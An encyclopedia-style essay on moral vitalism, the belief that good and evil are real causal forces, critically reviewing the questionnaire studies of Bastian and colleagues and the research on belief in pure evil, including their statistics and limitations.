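# Moral vitalism: the belief that good and evil are real forces, and its part in moral judgement

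## What moral vitalism is

Moral vitalism is the belief that forces of good and evil exist and can cause moral and immoral events. Someone who holds it may think that an evil force led a man to commit murder, or that a good force led a stranger to pull a child out of a river. Psychologists coined the term in 2015. They also built a short questionnaire, the Moral Vitalism Scale, on which people rate from 1 to 6 how far they agree with statements about such forces. "Moral vitalist" is shorthand for a person who scores high on the scale, though no cut-off separates believers from everyone else.

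The psychologists who coined the term "moral vitalism" open with an example from an American presidential election. On 3 September 2008, the day before Senator John McCain was to accept the Republican nomination, ABC News (2008) asked him whether he agreed with his running mate, Sarah Palin, who had told a church audience that American soldiers in Iraq were on a task from God. McCain replied that "we are facing a transcendent evil of radical Islamic extremism", and that it wanted to destroy everything Americans stood for, believed in and valued. The psychologists took him to be describing evil as a real force with aims of its own.

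McCain's remark is a weaker example than it looks. The quoted version leaves out the words "of radical Islamic extremism", which makes it seem that evil itself wants the destruction. In the full sentence, McCain may only be calling the extremism evil, and extremists can want destruction. The word "transcendent" is also weak evidence, since Truthdig's *A ‘Challenge’ Worth Challenging* lists "transcendent challenge" among his favourite stock lines in speeches. Moments earlier in the same interview, he had called earmarks (sums that legislators reserve for pet projects) a great evil, and nobody would take him to mean that an evil force was behind them.

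In calling earmarks evil, McCain was labelling an act as very bad. A speaker may also use the word to describe a person. When the pastor Rick Warren asked him about evil at a forum in August 2008, McCain's answer, as Religion Dispatches quotes it, began "Defeat it" and went straight on to Osama bin Laden, whom he would follow to the gates of hell. A speaker may also mean a force in the world that acts through bin Laden and would still exist after his death. McCain's remarks over a few weeks fit all of these readings, and his words alone do not show which he believed. The difference matters for interpreting the evidence, because most research on evil and punishment measures belief in evil persons, and a juror can think a killer is thoroughly evil without believing that any force made him so.

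### A belief in two parts

Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, credit the scale to the psychologist Brock Bastian and his colleagues. They restate the definition of moral vitalism as two beliefs, that forces of good and evil actually exist and that these forces may cause moral and immoral events. A moral vitalist holds both. A philosopher who thinks torture is objectively wrong believes in a moral fact, but she does not believe that the wrongness caused the torturer to act, so she is not a moral vitalist.

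Psychologists study whether people believe in such forces, not whether the forces exist, so they treat a high score as neither an error nor an insight. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can use the word "evil" without invoking dark powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), sceptics such as Inga Clendinnen and Philip Cole say that nobody can, and would abandon the word or confine it to fiction. Their opponents reply that most moral and political talk of evil is secular, and they define the word without reference to spirits. Because the philosophers' dispute is about what the word should mean, a survey could not settle it.

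Moral vitalism is what psychologists call a lay theory, an everyday and often unstated explanation of how some part of the world works. Another lay theory is that going out with wet hair gives you a cold, which people act on and warn their children about but rarely spell out. Belief in moral forces can be just as vague. A person may believe that evil has power and even intentions, yet be unable to say where it is or how it gets into people. This makes the belief hard to measure, because respondents may never have put it into words before reading the questionnaire. Someone who ticks "agree" may be deeply convinced or may only be responding to a familiar phrase.

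Rudnev and colleagues call moral vitalism a "filler explanation", a placeholder for whatever makes good and bad things happen. Cole makes almost the same point as a criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example is the murder of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. Other boys of that age with similar genes and upbringings do little harm, so these factors don't seem to fully explain the murder, and people add "evil" to fill the gap. Cole objects that this explains nothing, because it either appeals to supernatural forces, which do not exist, or amounts to admitting that the crime is a mystery. He may well be right, but a bad explanation can still satisfy the person who gives it, and the psychologists are interested in how it does so and what follows.

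### Life force, mana and magic

The name comes from biology. Vitalists held that living things differ from dead matter because they contain something immaterial, called a vital force, a vital spark or an entelechy. Boucher (2026), in *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?*, dates the doctrine's heyday to the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries and quotes Haldane's judgement that it remained the usual view among scientists until about 1850. Haldane also noted that the vital principle worked "blindly". It had no plans, unlike the soul in older accounts.

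Young children develop a similar idea without being taught it. Psychologists call such untaught ideas about living things folk biology. Inagaki and Hatano (1994), in *Young Children's Personifying and Vitalistic Biology*, argue that these ideas form a theory of sorts, a coherent body of knowledge that includes causes. Five- and six-year-olds in their research understood that a baby rabbit grows because it eats, and not because its owner wants it to. Children connect the food to the growth through a vital power. Their later review, *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004), describes this power as something that people take from food and water, that keeps them active and well and makes them grow, and that children readily extend to animals and even plants. In Japanese research summarised in KAKEN's *2013 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, mothers and preschool teachers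 also often gave vitalistic explanations of illness and injury.

The life force of folk biology is not in itself a moral idea. Inagaki and Hatano cite work by Siegal in which children aged four to eight attributed illness to medical causes, not moral ones. The life force supplies a model for an unseen power that makes things happen, but the model has to change a good deal before it fits good and evil. Moral vitalists tend to treat good and evil as agents that can intend and tempt, while the life force only nourishes living things such as rabbits.

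Some ideas in anthropology are closer to moral vitalism. Mana, a word from the languages of Oceania, means a power or efficacy that a chief, a stone or a spell may have. Marcel Mauss made it central to his 1902 theory of magic. "Soul-stuff" is an older anthropological term for an invisible personal substance that people in many societies have thought could pass from one body to another. The present-day idea that someone can feel a stranger's "bad vibes" is similar.

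Early anthropologists such as James Frazer sorted magical practices under two laws. Under the law of contagion, things that have touched continue to affect each other after they separate. A woman follows this law if she refuses to wear a sweater because a murderer once wore it, even though she knows it has been washed clean. Under the law of similarity, an image shares the properties of whatever it resembles, and like produces like. For example, most parents would hesitate to stab a photograph of their child. The psychologists Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin later studied such thinking in modern American adults.

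The laws of contagion and similarity each have a moral version. Moral contagion is the idea that a person's badness or goodness passes to others through direct or indirect contact, such as a handshake or a sweater the person has worn. The moral version of similarity applies to thoughts. If a fantasy of adultery resembles adultery closely enough, merely entertaining it seems dangerous, because it opens the mind to the same corruption as the act.

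Psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that a hidden, lasting nature makes a thing or person what it is, often appears alongside contagion. Most people would say that a tiger raised among sheep is still a tiger, even with no idea what makes it one. The same tendency leads people to think that a criminal did what he did because that is the kind of man he is. A moral vitalist can say instead that something got into him. Only the vitalist explanation requires a force outside the man, though the two are easy to confuse and plenty of people probably hold both.

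The most distinctive part of moral vitalism is that the forces do not have to reside in a person or object. Earlier work on magical thinking mostly tied an essence to its source, such as a murderer or a food. As Rudnev and colleagues describe the belief, moral forces are independent of people but can possess and influence them. This description covers nameless dark energies as well as gods and devils, so someone with no religion can score high on moral vitalism.

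The forces also come as an opposed pair, whereas mana and the life force have no evil counterpart. Good and evil each imply the other, and a person who sorts events between them has few places to put anything in the middle. This is an ancient theological idea. The Manichaeans taught that God and a Prince of Darkness, equal and eternal, were fighting over the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), in an entry on the metaphysics of evil, still presents a choice between evil as just another name for badness and evil as "an active, striving force that is opposed to the good". Augustine first accepted the Manichaean view, then gave it up for the Neoplatonist one, on which evil is only a lack of good, as disease is a lack of health. Since a lack cannot act on anyone, a devout person could have doctrinal reasons for disagreeing with the statement that evil is a force. This is one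 reason not to treat moral vitalism as religiosity under a new name. Whether the two differ in people's actual answers is an empirical question.

### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and researchers usually report it as correlations, regression weights and mediation effects. All the numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented.

A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation between people on one measure that goes along with variation on the other. An r of .50 means 25 per cent shared variance, and an r of .20 means 4 per cent, so a real correlation can still leave nearly all the variance unexplained. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. With 100 people, an observed r of .20 is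 compatible with a true value from about 0 to .38.

Suppose moral vitalism correlates at .40 with reluctance to wear the murderer's sweater. Religious people might score higher on both, in which case religiosity could produce the whole link. Regression addresses this by estimating the weight of each predictor while holding the others constant. With two predictors, the standardised weight of the one of interest is

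β = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is its correlation with the outcome, r₂ is the other predictor's correlation with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. If religiosity correlates at .50 with the reluctance and at .60 with moral vitalism, then β = (.40 − .30) / (1 − .36), or about .16. Among equally religious people, in other words, a score one standard deviation higher on moral vitalism (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) goes with reluctance .16 of a standard deviation higher. Most of the original link has gone. What remains depends on the controls: a trait that nobody measured cannot be held constant, and if the religiosity questionnaire is crude, some of religion's influence will end up in the β for moral vitalism.

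Mediation is the claim that one variable affects another through a third. For example, a researcher might propose that moral vitalism raises disgust, which in turn makes people refuse the sweater. She estimates the link from the belief to disgust, say .50, and the link from disgust to refusal with the belief held constant, say .40. Their product, .20, is the indirect effect. If the total link between belief and refusal is .30, the remaining .10 is the direct effect, which does not pass through disgust.

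None of these figures shows that moral vitalism causes the judgements. The mediation analysis could give the same result if the order were reversed, with people recoiling from the sweater first and then invoking evil to justify their reaction. The surest test is to change the belief in some people, chosen at random, and see whether their judgements also change, but a belief about the nature of good and evil is hard to change in a half-hour study.

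### Three accounts of belief in evil

Rudnev and colleagues compare moral vitalism with accounts of moral judgement that start from a person's character and those that start from harm.

On the moral vitalist account, people explain good and bad deeds partly by forces that exist independently of people and can enter them and move them to act. On the character account, people believe that certain individuals are evil by nature and do harm because of this and because they enjoy it. This is known as belief in pure evil. On the harm account, which draws on the theory of dyadic morality, people first perceive an agent hurting a victim, and their belief in evil follows from that perception.

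One person could fit all three descriptions at the same time. Researchers disagree about which of these thoughts explains moral judgement, and whether belief in a force explains anything that thoughts about the villain and the victim do not.

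## The case that people believe in moral forces

In *Moral Vitalism* (2015), which introduced the term, Bastian, Bain and colleagues argue that belief in moral forces explains things that thoughts about villains and victims leave unexplained. Suppose a quiet man with no criminal record stabs a stranger on a bus. Onlookers see an attacker and a victim, and they may add that the man was evil underneath, but neither thought explains why such attacks happen at all, or why this man attacked someone after forty harmless years. A moral vitalist can explain both by saying that evil is a real force and that it entered the man.

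Rudnev and colleagues argue that the theory adds to harm-based accounts by addressing why there are perpetrators and victims at all, which people still want to know after identifying both. They contrast it with moral foundations theory, which holds that morality grew out of the need to protect persons, groups and norms. They suggest that morality may consist as much in people's beliefs about the world as in the grounds for their judgments. The idea is attractive, but the 2015 studies do not test it. Nobody asked the participants to explain a crime, or measured whether mentioning evil left them less puzzled by it.

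The argument from fear is easier to test. If danger lies in bad people, it makes sense to avoid them, and a murderer in prison is no threat to anyone outside. But if evil is a force, something can be dangerous without a bad person being involved, such as a séance among nice people or a daydream. If people who believe in moral forces fear such things, and people who believe only in evil persons do not, then belief in forces explains a fear that belief in evil persons can't.

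### From force to precaution

According to this belief, an outside force enters a person through moral contagion or an immoral thought. This requires people to think of the self as permeable to outside influences. Once inside, the force changes the person's character, and he begins to lie, cheat or lust. A believer therefore has reason to avoid wicked people and their belongings, and to police his own thoughts.

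Bastian and colleagues tested parts of this sequence in separate studies. Study 3 was about possession and the change of character, Study 4 was about contact, and Study 5 was about thoughts and the effort to control them. No study followed the same people through the whole sequence.

They also expected evil to be more prominent than good in people's thinking. Earlier research had found that the idea of being contaminated by bad people is more common and more robust than the idea of being improved by good ones, and that people are more likely to attribute a random event to an outside agent when it turns out badly. The expectation is reasonable, but the three studies don't test it, because they include no morally good counterpart to the séance or the wicked man's belongings.

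### Cockroaches, sweaters and a dictionary

Before 2015, contact was the best-supported part of the process. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Rozin, Nemeroff and their collaborators found that educated Westerners recoil from harmless objects with a nasty history. People were reluctant to drink orange juice after a sterilised cockroach had been in it, and they disliked the idea of wearing Hitler's sweater. Things a bad person had used put them off much more than things he had only owned. *Contamination without contact* cites later research in which people were reluctant to accept a healthy heart from a murderer.

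Fear of germs could explain some of this, but it doesn't explain other findings as well. *Operation of the sympathetic magical law of contagion in interpersonal attitudes*, an early study of Americans, reports signs of "backward" contagion, the belief that someone can influence a person by doing something to his possessions or bodily residues, even though germs on a lost glove can't travel back to its owner.

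Belief in moral forces cannot explain all of people's aversion to wearing a stranger's clothes. The textbook chapter *Disgust* describes a study in which Rozin, Markwith and McCauley asked college students and their parents how they would feel about wearing a sweater that a male stranger had worn. The strangers included a convicted murderer and a man with tuberculosis, and the study also covered misfortune, such as an accident. The chapter lists misfortune as one of four sources of this kind of disgust, along with disease, moral taint and unfamiliarity. An accident victim is neither infectious nor guilty, so a belief that evil can be caught would not explain an aversion to his sweater.

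Other explanations don't involve any transfer. Hitler's sweater might be unpleasant because it brings Hitler to mind, or because wearing it would look like approval. Fedotova and Rozin (2018) tested both explanations in *Contamination, association, or social communication*. They asked 131 Americans to choose between holding an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used and holding a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf*. About 69 per cent said *Mein Kampf* reminded them more of Hitler. But only 43 per cent preferred to hold the dictionary, while 47 per cent preferred *Mein Kampf*.

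Another pair of objects, a laundered blanket that members of an al-Qaeda cell had used and a new blanket that looked like the al-Qaeda flag, gave a clearer result. About 59 per cent of people said the flag blanket reminded them more of al-Qaeda, and 60 per cent would rather wrap themselves in it than in the used one. These totals mean that at least 24 of the 131 people preferred the blanket that reminded them more of al-Qaeda.

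In a memory test, people recalled pairs of objects that touched no better than pairs that were only close together, so contact does not seem to work by strengthening an association. In a third study, people wanted gloves to handle a contaminated object even when they were going to destroy it. Destroying an object already shows clearly that you reject it, so they had little need of gloves to show this. Fedotova and Rozin conclude that reminders and social signals are partial explanations at best. That seems right, though the near-even split over Hitler's books suggests that reminders have some effect.

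These experiments make it plausible that people think something passes from wicked people to the things they touch, but they do not show that people take it to be a force of evil. The essence in Hitler's sweater could simply be his own, rather than an evil that exists apart from him. *Contamination without contact* finds that people believe an essence can pass into an object through someone's intention alone, without touch. This kind of contagion is also less closely tied to disgust, so it looks less like a misplaced fear of germs, but the essence still comes from a particular person. Bastian and colleagues added a measure of belief in the forces themselves, to see whether people who hold it are more fearful than people who don't.

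### A soul for ten dollars

Study 3 recruited 223 North Americans online. They filled in the Moral Vitalism Scale, then questionnaires on belief in pure evil, belief in pure good, religious fundamentalism and intrinsic religiosity (roughly, how far someone lives by their faith for its own sake). They then read two stories. In one, John's friends, who are adventurous but generally good people, bet him ten dollars to sign a paper stating that he has sold his soul to the devil. He signs, and they post it on the internet. In the other, Kristen and her friends look up how to hold a séance and hold one for fun.

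Participants rated from 1 to 7 how dangerous each act was. They also answered yes or no when asked whether John or Kristen was at risk of possession by evil, and rated how likely each person was, as a result, to have lustful thoughts, tell a lie, cheat, become aggressive or treat others unfairly. The researchers combined these last ratings into a measure of character change and averaged every measure across the two stories.

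Moral vitalism correlated with all three outcomes: .65 with danger, .48 with possession and .54 with character change. The regressions included it and the other four beliefs as predictors. An asterisk marks a regression weight whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Predictor | Danger | Possession | Character change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vitalism | .28* | .21* | .21* |
| Religious fundamentalism | .35* | .27* | .49* |
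| Intrinsic religiosity | .29* | .19 | −.03 |
| Belief in pure evil | −.05 | .06 | .10 |
| Belief in pure good | −.02 | −.06 | −.04 |

The row for belief in pure evil is the best evidence in the paper that people distinguish between forces and persons. On its own, that belief correlated with the three outcomes at between .33 and .40, but the relationship almost disappeared when the other beliefs were held constant. We should expect this from the theory, because neither story contains an evil person, and someone who thinks that a few people are rotten by nature has no particular reason to worry about John.

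Religious fundamentalism is the more serious competing explanation, with a larger weight than moral vitalism on every outcome. The choice of stories makes this likely, because one features the devil and the other a séance, and a Christian who takes Satan literally will see danger in both, whatever she thinks about nameless forces. A story without religious elements, such as one about a family moving into a house where a massacre took place, would have been a better test of a belief that is supposed to extend beyond religion. Still, moral vitalism kept a weight of its own alongside two measures of religion, which is some evidence that it is distinct from religious belief.

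The possession question is also very similar to one of the scale's five statements, "The forces of good and evil often motivate human behavior." Anyone who has just agreed with that statement has already accepted part of the idea that evil could possess John, so part of the correlation may come from people trying to be consistent. Character change is less similar to the scale's wording, which doesn't mention lying or cheating. I would give that result more weight if its interval weren't so wide (.05 to .38).

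Only about 22 per cent of the answers to the possession question were "yes" (the average was 0.22, with "no" scored 0 and "yes" scored 1). The same people averaged 3.86 on the Moral Vitalism Scale, a little above its midpoint of 3.5. People evidently agree much more readily that forces of good and evil exist than that one of them might possess a young man because of a ten-dollar dare. Bastian and colleagues conclude that moral vitalists believe such acts lead to possession. The data support the weaker claim that people with higher scores are more likely to say so.

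The study also does not establish the theory's order of events, in which possession comes first and bad behaviour follows. The two answers correlated at .55, but the researchers did not test whether one accounted for the other. A participant could have expected John to start lying simply because they thought young men who take such dares keep bad company.

### The wrapped biscuit

The participants in Study 4 were 114 first-year psychology students in Australia, of whom 58 were Christian and 46 had no religion. They imagined eating an apple or a chocolate biscuit from Coles, a supermarket chain, and rated their disgust from 0 to 4. The food was clean, had been lying on the floor, had come back from a thief, or had come from the shopping basket of a convicted child molester whom the police caught in the store.

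The apple in the thief and child molester versions was unwashed, but the biscuit was still in its wrapper. Refusing the apple might be ordinary hygiene, because it could carry the man's germs, but germs on a wrapper do not reach the biscuit. If people who believe in moral forces are disgusted by the biscuit too, they presumably think something other than germs has got through. Moral vitalism correlated with disgust at the wrapped biscuit at .38 for both the thief and the child molester, slightly more strongly than with disgust at the apple (.31 and .32).

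The researchers then combined the data for the apple and the biscuit and ran regressions controlling for the students' general sensitivity to disgust, their belief that biology determines what kind of person someone is, and their ratings of the clean food and the food from the floor. Moral vitalism had a weight of .25 for the thief and .29 for the child molester. The belief about biology had no reliable weight for either. Because the regressions combine the foods, they give no separate controlled figure for the wrapped biscuit, the food that matters most to the argument.

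Students with higher moral vitalism scores were also more disgusted by a washed apple (r = .22) and a clean biscuit (r = .24), neither of which a wicked person had touched. The theory does not explain this result, which Bastian and colleagues call unexpected. Some students may have given higher ratings to everything. Agreeing with any of the scale's five statements raises the score, and Rudnev and colleagues concede that scores may therefore include a general tendency to agree.

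Holding the clean-food ratings constant should deal with some of this, and the weights for the thief and the child molester remained after that adjustment. But the control is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone found clean food disgusting. The average ratings were 0.14 for the biscuit and 0.11 for the apple, so they could do little to separate people who tend to give high ratings from those who don't.

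The thief was not very contaminating, either. His biscuit averaged 1.31, against 1.29 for the one from the floor, and his apple scored slightly lower than the floor apple. Only the child molester's biscuit scored clearly higher, at 1.78. He is also the man people would least like to think about while eating. Fedotova and Rozin later separated contamination from unpleasant reminders, but this study did not.

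More importantly, Study 4 did not measure belief in pure evil. A student who thinks that a child molester is purely evil, and that his nature passes to the things he handles, would give the same ratings without believing in any force outside the man. The regressions also did not control for religiosity. The study therefore links moral vitalism to moral contagion, but it does not show whether the link comes from belief in evil forces or from belief in evil people.

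### A guilty thought and a president

Fear of one's own thoughts is harder to explain by belief in bad people, since no one else is involved. Study 5 used 113 American Christians, recruited online, so that the word "sin" would mean something to every participant. Participants in one condition recalled a "sin of the flesh" that they had enjoyed and felt guilty about. Anyone too embarrassed to describe a sexual sin could type "Yes" instead. Participants in the control condition named an American president they liked and respected.

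All participants then let their minds wander for two minutes while trying not to think of the sin or the president, and entered a "1" in a box each time the thought came back. The psychologist Daniel Wegner had shown that trying to suppress a thought tends to make it return more often. Afterwards, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether the forces of good and evil had influenced their thoughts.

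Among those who had suppressed a sin, each step up in moral vitalism multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 6.57. Someone with a one-in-five chance of answering "yes" would, one step higher, have a chance of about 62 per cent. Among those who had suppressed a president, moral vitalism had practically no relation to the answer (odds ratio 0.98). The difference between the conditions was statistically reliable (p = .005) and remained so when the researchers controlled for religiosity or political orientation. The size of the effect among those who had suppressed a sin is much less certain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 2 to 23.

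Participants also rated how much they would like to read and learn more about two articles, one offering strategies for keeping out unwanted thoughts and the other recommending letting one's thoughts rule. After thinking of a sin, people with higher moral vitalism scores were more interested in the article on control (β = .36). After thinking of a president, they were if anything less interested (β = −.24, just short of significance). Moral vitalism did not predict interest in the other article in either condition. This supports the theory because it suggests that moral vitalists wanted control in particular, and were not just more interested in reading about the mind.

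The negative weight in the president condition is odd because the theory predicts no relation there, and this apparent reversal accounts for a good part of the difference between the conditions. The reported models also leave out how often each person's thought came back. If the thought of the sin came back more often to people who score high on the scale, they had a practical reason to want help with it.

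The choice of control is also a problem, because a sexual sin and a favourite president differ in guilt, embarrassment and privacy, as well as in whether evil might be involved. Few people have reason to attribute a stray thought about a president to the forces of good and evil. A better comparison would have been a memory that is painful but not sinful, such as a humiliating mistake at work. All the participants were Christians, so some may also have learned from their church that a lustful thought is itself a sin, and a general religiosity score would not fully capture that teaching.

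### What followed

The researchers changed something between groups only in Study 5, where they varied what participants thought about but not their belief in moral forces. All three studies measured moral vitalism with a questionnaire and then asked for more self-reports, without requiring anyone to eat the biscuit. The samples in Studies 4 and 5 were small, and the weight of .25 for the thief's food is compatible with a true value from .08 to .41.

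Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate the belief, and they doubt that a short prompt could change it. Prompts have shifted other lay theories, but the researchers think beliefs about good and evil are too central to a person's worldview to shift so easily. If they are right, we would learn little from a failed attempt to change the belief, since they have already given a reason to expect failure. Studying people before and after a religious conversion might be more informative, although conversion changes many other things too.

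By October 2026, no independent replication of the three studies, successful or failed, had come to light. Bastian and colleagues' paper had 19 citations by May 2026, according to the University of Bath's record of it. The scale has been used since, but the best-documented uses come from teams that overlap with the original one. Rudnev and colleagues, who include Bastian, Gómez and Swann from the original paper, gave it to students in 28 cultural groups to see whether scores are comparable across them. They also cite a study by Bastian and others that relates moral vitalism to the history of disease. Neither project retested the findings on possession, moral contagion and impure thoughts, which rest on one sample each. Other researchers may not have tried to replicate them, or may have left null results unpublished.

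## The view that people locate evil in persons

Someone who calls a murderer evil may mean only that he is cruel and enjoys it. On this view, belief in evil is an extreme case of the familiar habit of explaining what people do by what they are like. People say that a man tortures strangers because he is evil, just as they say that a man shouts at waiters because he is rude, and neither explanation requires a force.

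Webster and Saucier (2013), in *Angels and Demons Are Among Us*, connect the belief to research on how readily people infer a bad character from bad behaviour. They quote the psychologist John Darley's version of the inference, "behind evil actions must lie evil individuals". They add that people want quick and comforting explanations of terrible events so they can keep thinking the world is basically fair.

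Some philosophers defend a similar idea without reference to the supernatural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eve Garrard argues that evil acts come from a particular kind of motive, so that calling an act evil partly explains it. This would answer Philip Cole's complaint that people who call an act evil are only invoking supernatural forces or admitting to a mystery. But the answer depends on how well the motive is described, and describing it as "the kind of motive that evil acts have" would explain very little.

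### The myth of pure evil

In his 1997 book *Evil*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister described this belief in detail and called it the "myth of pure evil". He chose the word "myth" because he thinks the belief is mostly false. In his view, most violence comes from ordinary motives such as ambition, lust, fear, pride and idealism. He devotes one chapter to the joy of hurting people and others to greed, revenge and true believers. His eight components of the myth describe how people imagine evildoers.

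Webster and Saucier turned the description into a questionnaire. They wrote 65 statements about evil, covering Baumeister's eight components and four more they took from other psychologists: that trying to understand evil is futile, that there is too much evil in the world, that circumstances do little to produce it, and that pure evil exists. They also wrote 53 statements about pure good. Two groups of introductory psychology students, 255 in Study 1 and 297 in Study 2, rated their agreement with every statement on a scale from 1 to 7.

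A statement stayed in if its item-total correlation, which measures how closely answers to it follow the total score, was at least .30 in both groups. This cut-off, a compromise between the .20 and .40 that different textbooks recommend, left 22 statements about evil and 28 about good.

| Component of the myth | Statements in the final scale |
|---|---|
| Evil people harm others on purpose | 4 |
| They do it mainly for pleasure | 4 |
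| Their victims are innocent and good | 0 |
| Evil is the opposite of order, peace and stability | 4 |
| Evil people are outsiders | 0 |
| They are born evil or corrupted for ever | 4 |
| They are egotists | 3 |
| They cannot control their emotions, especially rage | 1 |

The other two statements are "Some people are just pure evil" and a recommendation to get rid of evil people instead of trying to understand them.

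A statement that everybody agrees with can fail the .30 test because it doesn't separate believers from doubters. The innocent victim may have dropped out for this reason, although Webster and Saucier don't say so. Innocence still appears in another component, in the statement "People who commit evil acts always mean to harm innocent people." The outsider, however, no longer appears in the wording. This is an advantage, because students who scored higher on belief in pure evil were somewhat more prejudiced against Muslims and Iranians (r = .18), and that correlation can't be attributed to statements about foreigners in the scale.

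The loss of the statements about circumstances is more awkward for the character account, which predicts that people who explain cruelty by character should be less likely to explain it by circumstances. Apparently the link isn't strong enough to pass the test. A student may think that some people are pure evil and also that a brutal childhood helps to make them so.

Webster and Saucier argue that the components form one belief, as Baumeister proposed, because the scale has high internal consistency. They measure this with alpha, a figure that approaches 1 as the answers to different statements go together. In their studies it was between .88 and .95 for belief in pure evil. But alpha also rises with the number of statements. If k is the number of statements and r the average correlation between any two of them, then

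α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 22 statements, an average correlation of only .25 gives an alpha of .88. The researchers had already removed the statements that didn't fit, along with two of Baumeister's eight components. Factor analysis, which identifies separate clusters among the answers, would have been a more direct test, but they chose reliability analysis because it was simpler. So the scale measures something coherent, but its alpha is poor evidence for Baumeister's theory.

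Like the Moral Vitalism Scale, the scale for pure evil may also measure a general tendency to agree, since agreeing with any of its 22 statements raises the score. The scale for pure good is less prone to this problem because agreeing with ten of its 28 statements lowers the score (for example, "'Pure good' only exists in fictional stories").

### What the two beliefs predict

In Study 3, 57 students from Study 2 answered the questionnaires again about two months later. Their scores correlated with their earlier ones at .63 for evil and .78 for good, so neither belief is just a passing mood. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also answered questions about criminal punishment, those in Study 4 (132 students) about foreign policy, and those in Study 5 (101 students) about religion and domestic policy. The table gives the main correlations, with an asterisk next to those that are statistically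 reliable.

| Support for | Study | Belief in pure evil | Belief in pure good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty | 1 | .32* | −.21* |
| The death penalty | 2 | .31* | −.14* |
| Rehabilitating criminals | 1 | −.27* | .38* |
| Rehabilitating criminals | 2 | −.21* | .32* |
| Torture | 4 | .25* | −.25* |
| Pre-emptive military force | 4 | .42* | −.10 |
| Force against Iran if provoked | 4 | .28* | .32* |
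| Diplomacy | 4 | −.05 | .40* |
| Policies for racial equality | 5 | −.29* | .16 |
| Social programmes | 5 | −.30* | .09 |

The results on crime are less impressive than they look because the two sets of questions overlap. Five of the 22 statements favour getting rid of evil people, locking them up for good or giving up on reforming them. A student who agrees that "There is no point in trying to reform evil people" and then opposes rehabilitation has, to some extent, given the same opinion twice. Given this overlap, correlations of .2 to .3 are modest.

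Attitudes to war and torture are a better test, because the scale has no items about them. Belief in pure evil still predicted support for pre-emptive force when the researchers controlled for related attitudes (β = .35), which is probably the strongest result in the paper. With the same controls, it also predicted support for torture, but less strongly (β = .16). People who believe in evil persons seem to favour striking first, though they were no more opposed to diplomacy than anyone else. They also saw the world as more dangerous (r = .43), which would make striking first seem safer than waiting.

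Belief in pure good correlated with empathy (r = .55 with concern for others) and with support for peacemaking. But with related attitudes held constant, it also predicted support for force against a provocative Iran, and did so more strongly than belief in pure evil (β = .41 against .16). Of the 17 social programmes in Study 5, it correlated reliably with support for only two, free school lunches and free health care for poor children. In *Angels everywhere?*, a later experiment about a hero who catches a criminal, people with a stronger belief in pure good venerated the hero more only if he was an altruist, and they were no keener to give him an award.

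In all these studies, the correlations between the two beliefs were close to zero. If people thought of good and evil as a pair of opposed forces, as in moral vitalism, those who believed in one should also tend to believe in the other. If they are thinking about kinds of person, they can consistently believe in monsters but not in saints, or the reverse. The students' answers fit the second explanation. However, the same two scales correlated at .36 in the sample that Bastian and colleagues recruited for their study of possession, so the independence may be peculiar to the students.

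Those students all attended one Midwestern university less than 20 miles from a large military base, which Webster and Saucier suggest may explain some of the answers about Iran. Their average scores for belief in pure evil were between 3.60 and 4.07, where 4 is the midpoint, so strong believers were a minority. Webster, Morrone and colleagues later used two nationwide American samples, of 384 and 345 people, in *Using trait and moral theories to understand belief in pure evil* (2021). They found that agreeable people and those who put moral weight on care and harm believed more in pure good. Webster still hoped to test the scales abroad, but in PsyPost's *New psychology research suggests that belief in pure evil can put blinders* (2021) called validating them in other languages and countries "a huge undertaking".

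The evidence so far does not show that calling a person evil differs from calling his act evil. Wheat and Goodwin (2025), in *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, asked 238 students to rate both, from 0 to 6, for crimes that ranged from accidentally taking someone's umbrella to murder. In a model that included both ratings, each extra point for the evil of the person was associated with .15 of a point more support for executing him, and the evil of the act added nothing. For punishment in general, the rating of the act had a stronger association than the rating of the person (.30 against .16). So people seem to draw on a judgement about the person himself, at least when deciding whether he should be executed. But the ratings don't show whether the students located the evil in him, because a student who thought that a dark force had taken him over could also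 have rated him a 6.

### A stain on the soul

Webster and Saucier kept religious language out of their statements to avoid measuring religious doctrine. They appear to have succeeded for evil, since belief in pure evil was unrelated to Christian devoutness in Study 5 (r = .05). Belief in pure good correlated with devoutness at .44, so their claim that both beliefs are distinct from religion is somewhat overstated. They also suspected that belief in pure evil would be more strongly linked to religion in a more evangelical sample. In Bastian and colleagues' sample, it did correlate with religious fundamentalism, at .45.

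Baumeister thought religion was probably the best place to learn how people think about evil. If many people think of an evil man as influenced by the devil, a questionnaire that leaves out the devil can't show that they attribute evil to character alone.

Some supernatural language remains in the scales. In one statement, evil people have "an evil essence, like a stain on their souls" that hardly anything can remove. Another is "Even the forces of good cannot change an evildoer's heart." The scale for pure good includes "The forces of evil will fail when they try to corrupt pure-hearted people." A moral vitalist could take the talk of forces literally, while someone else might read it as a figure of speech. Belief in pure evil and moral vitalism correlated at .61 in Bastian and colleagues' sample, but two of the 22 statements are too few to account for much of that correlation by themselves.

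An essence is supposed to be what a thing is, but a stain gets onto something that was clean before. Baumeister's sixth component has the same ambiguity, because it allows that people may be born evil or "forever corrupted by evil". No outside force is needed to explain a person born evil, whereas a corrupted person has been changed by something external, even if only bad company, and may afterwards look exactly like someone born evil. The statement "Evil people are just compelled to harm others" raises a similar problem, since it leaves out what compels them.

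### Was he ever gentle?

People who believe evil is an essence inside a person still have different expectations from people who believe it is a force outside him. The difference would show if a quiet man stabbed a stranger on a bus after forty harmless years, had no grudge against the victim, and wept when the police arrived.

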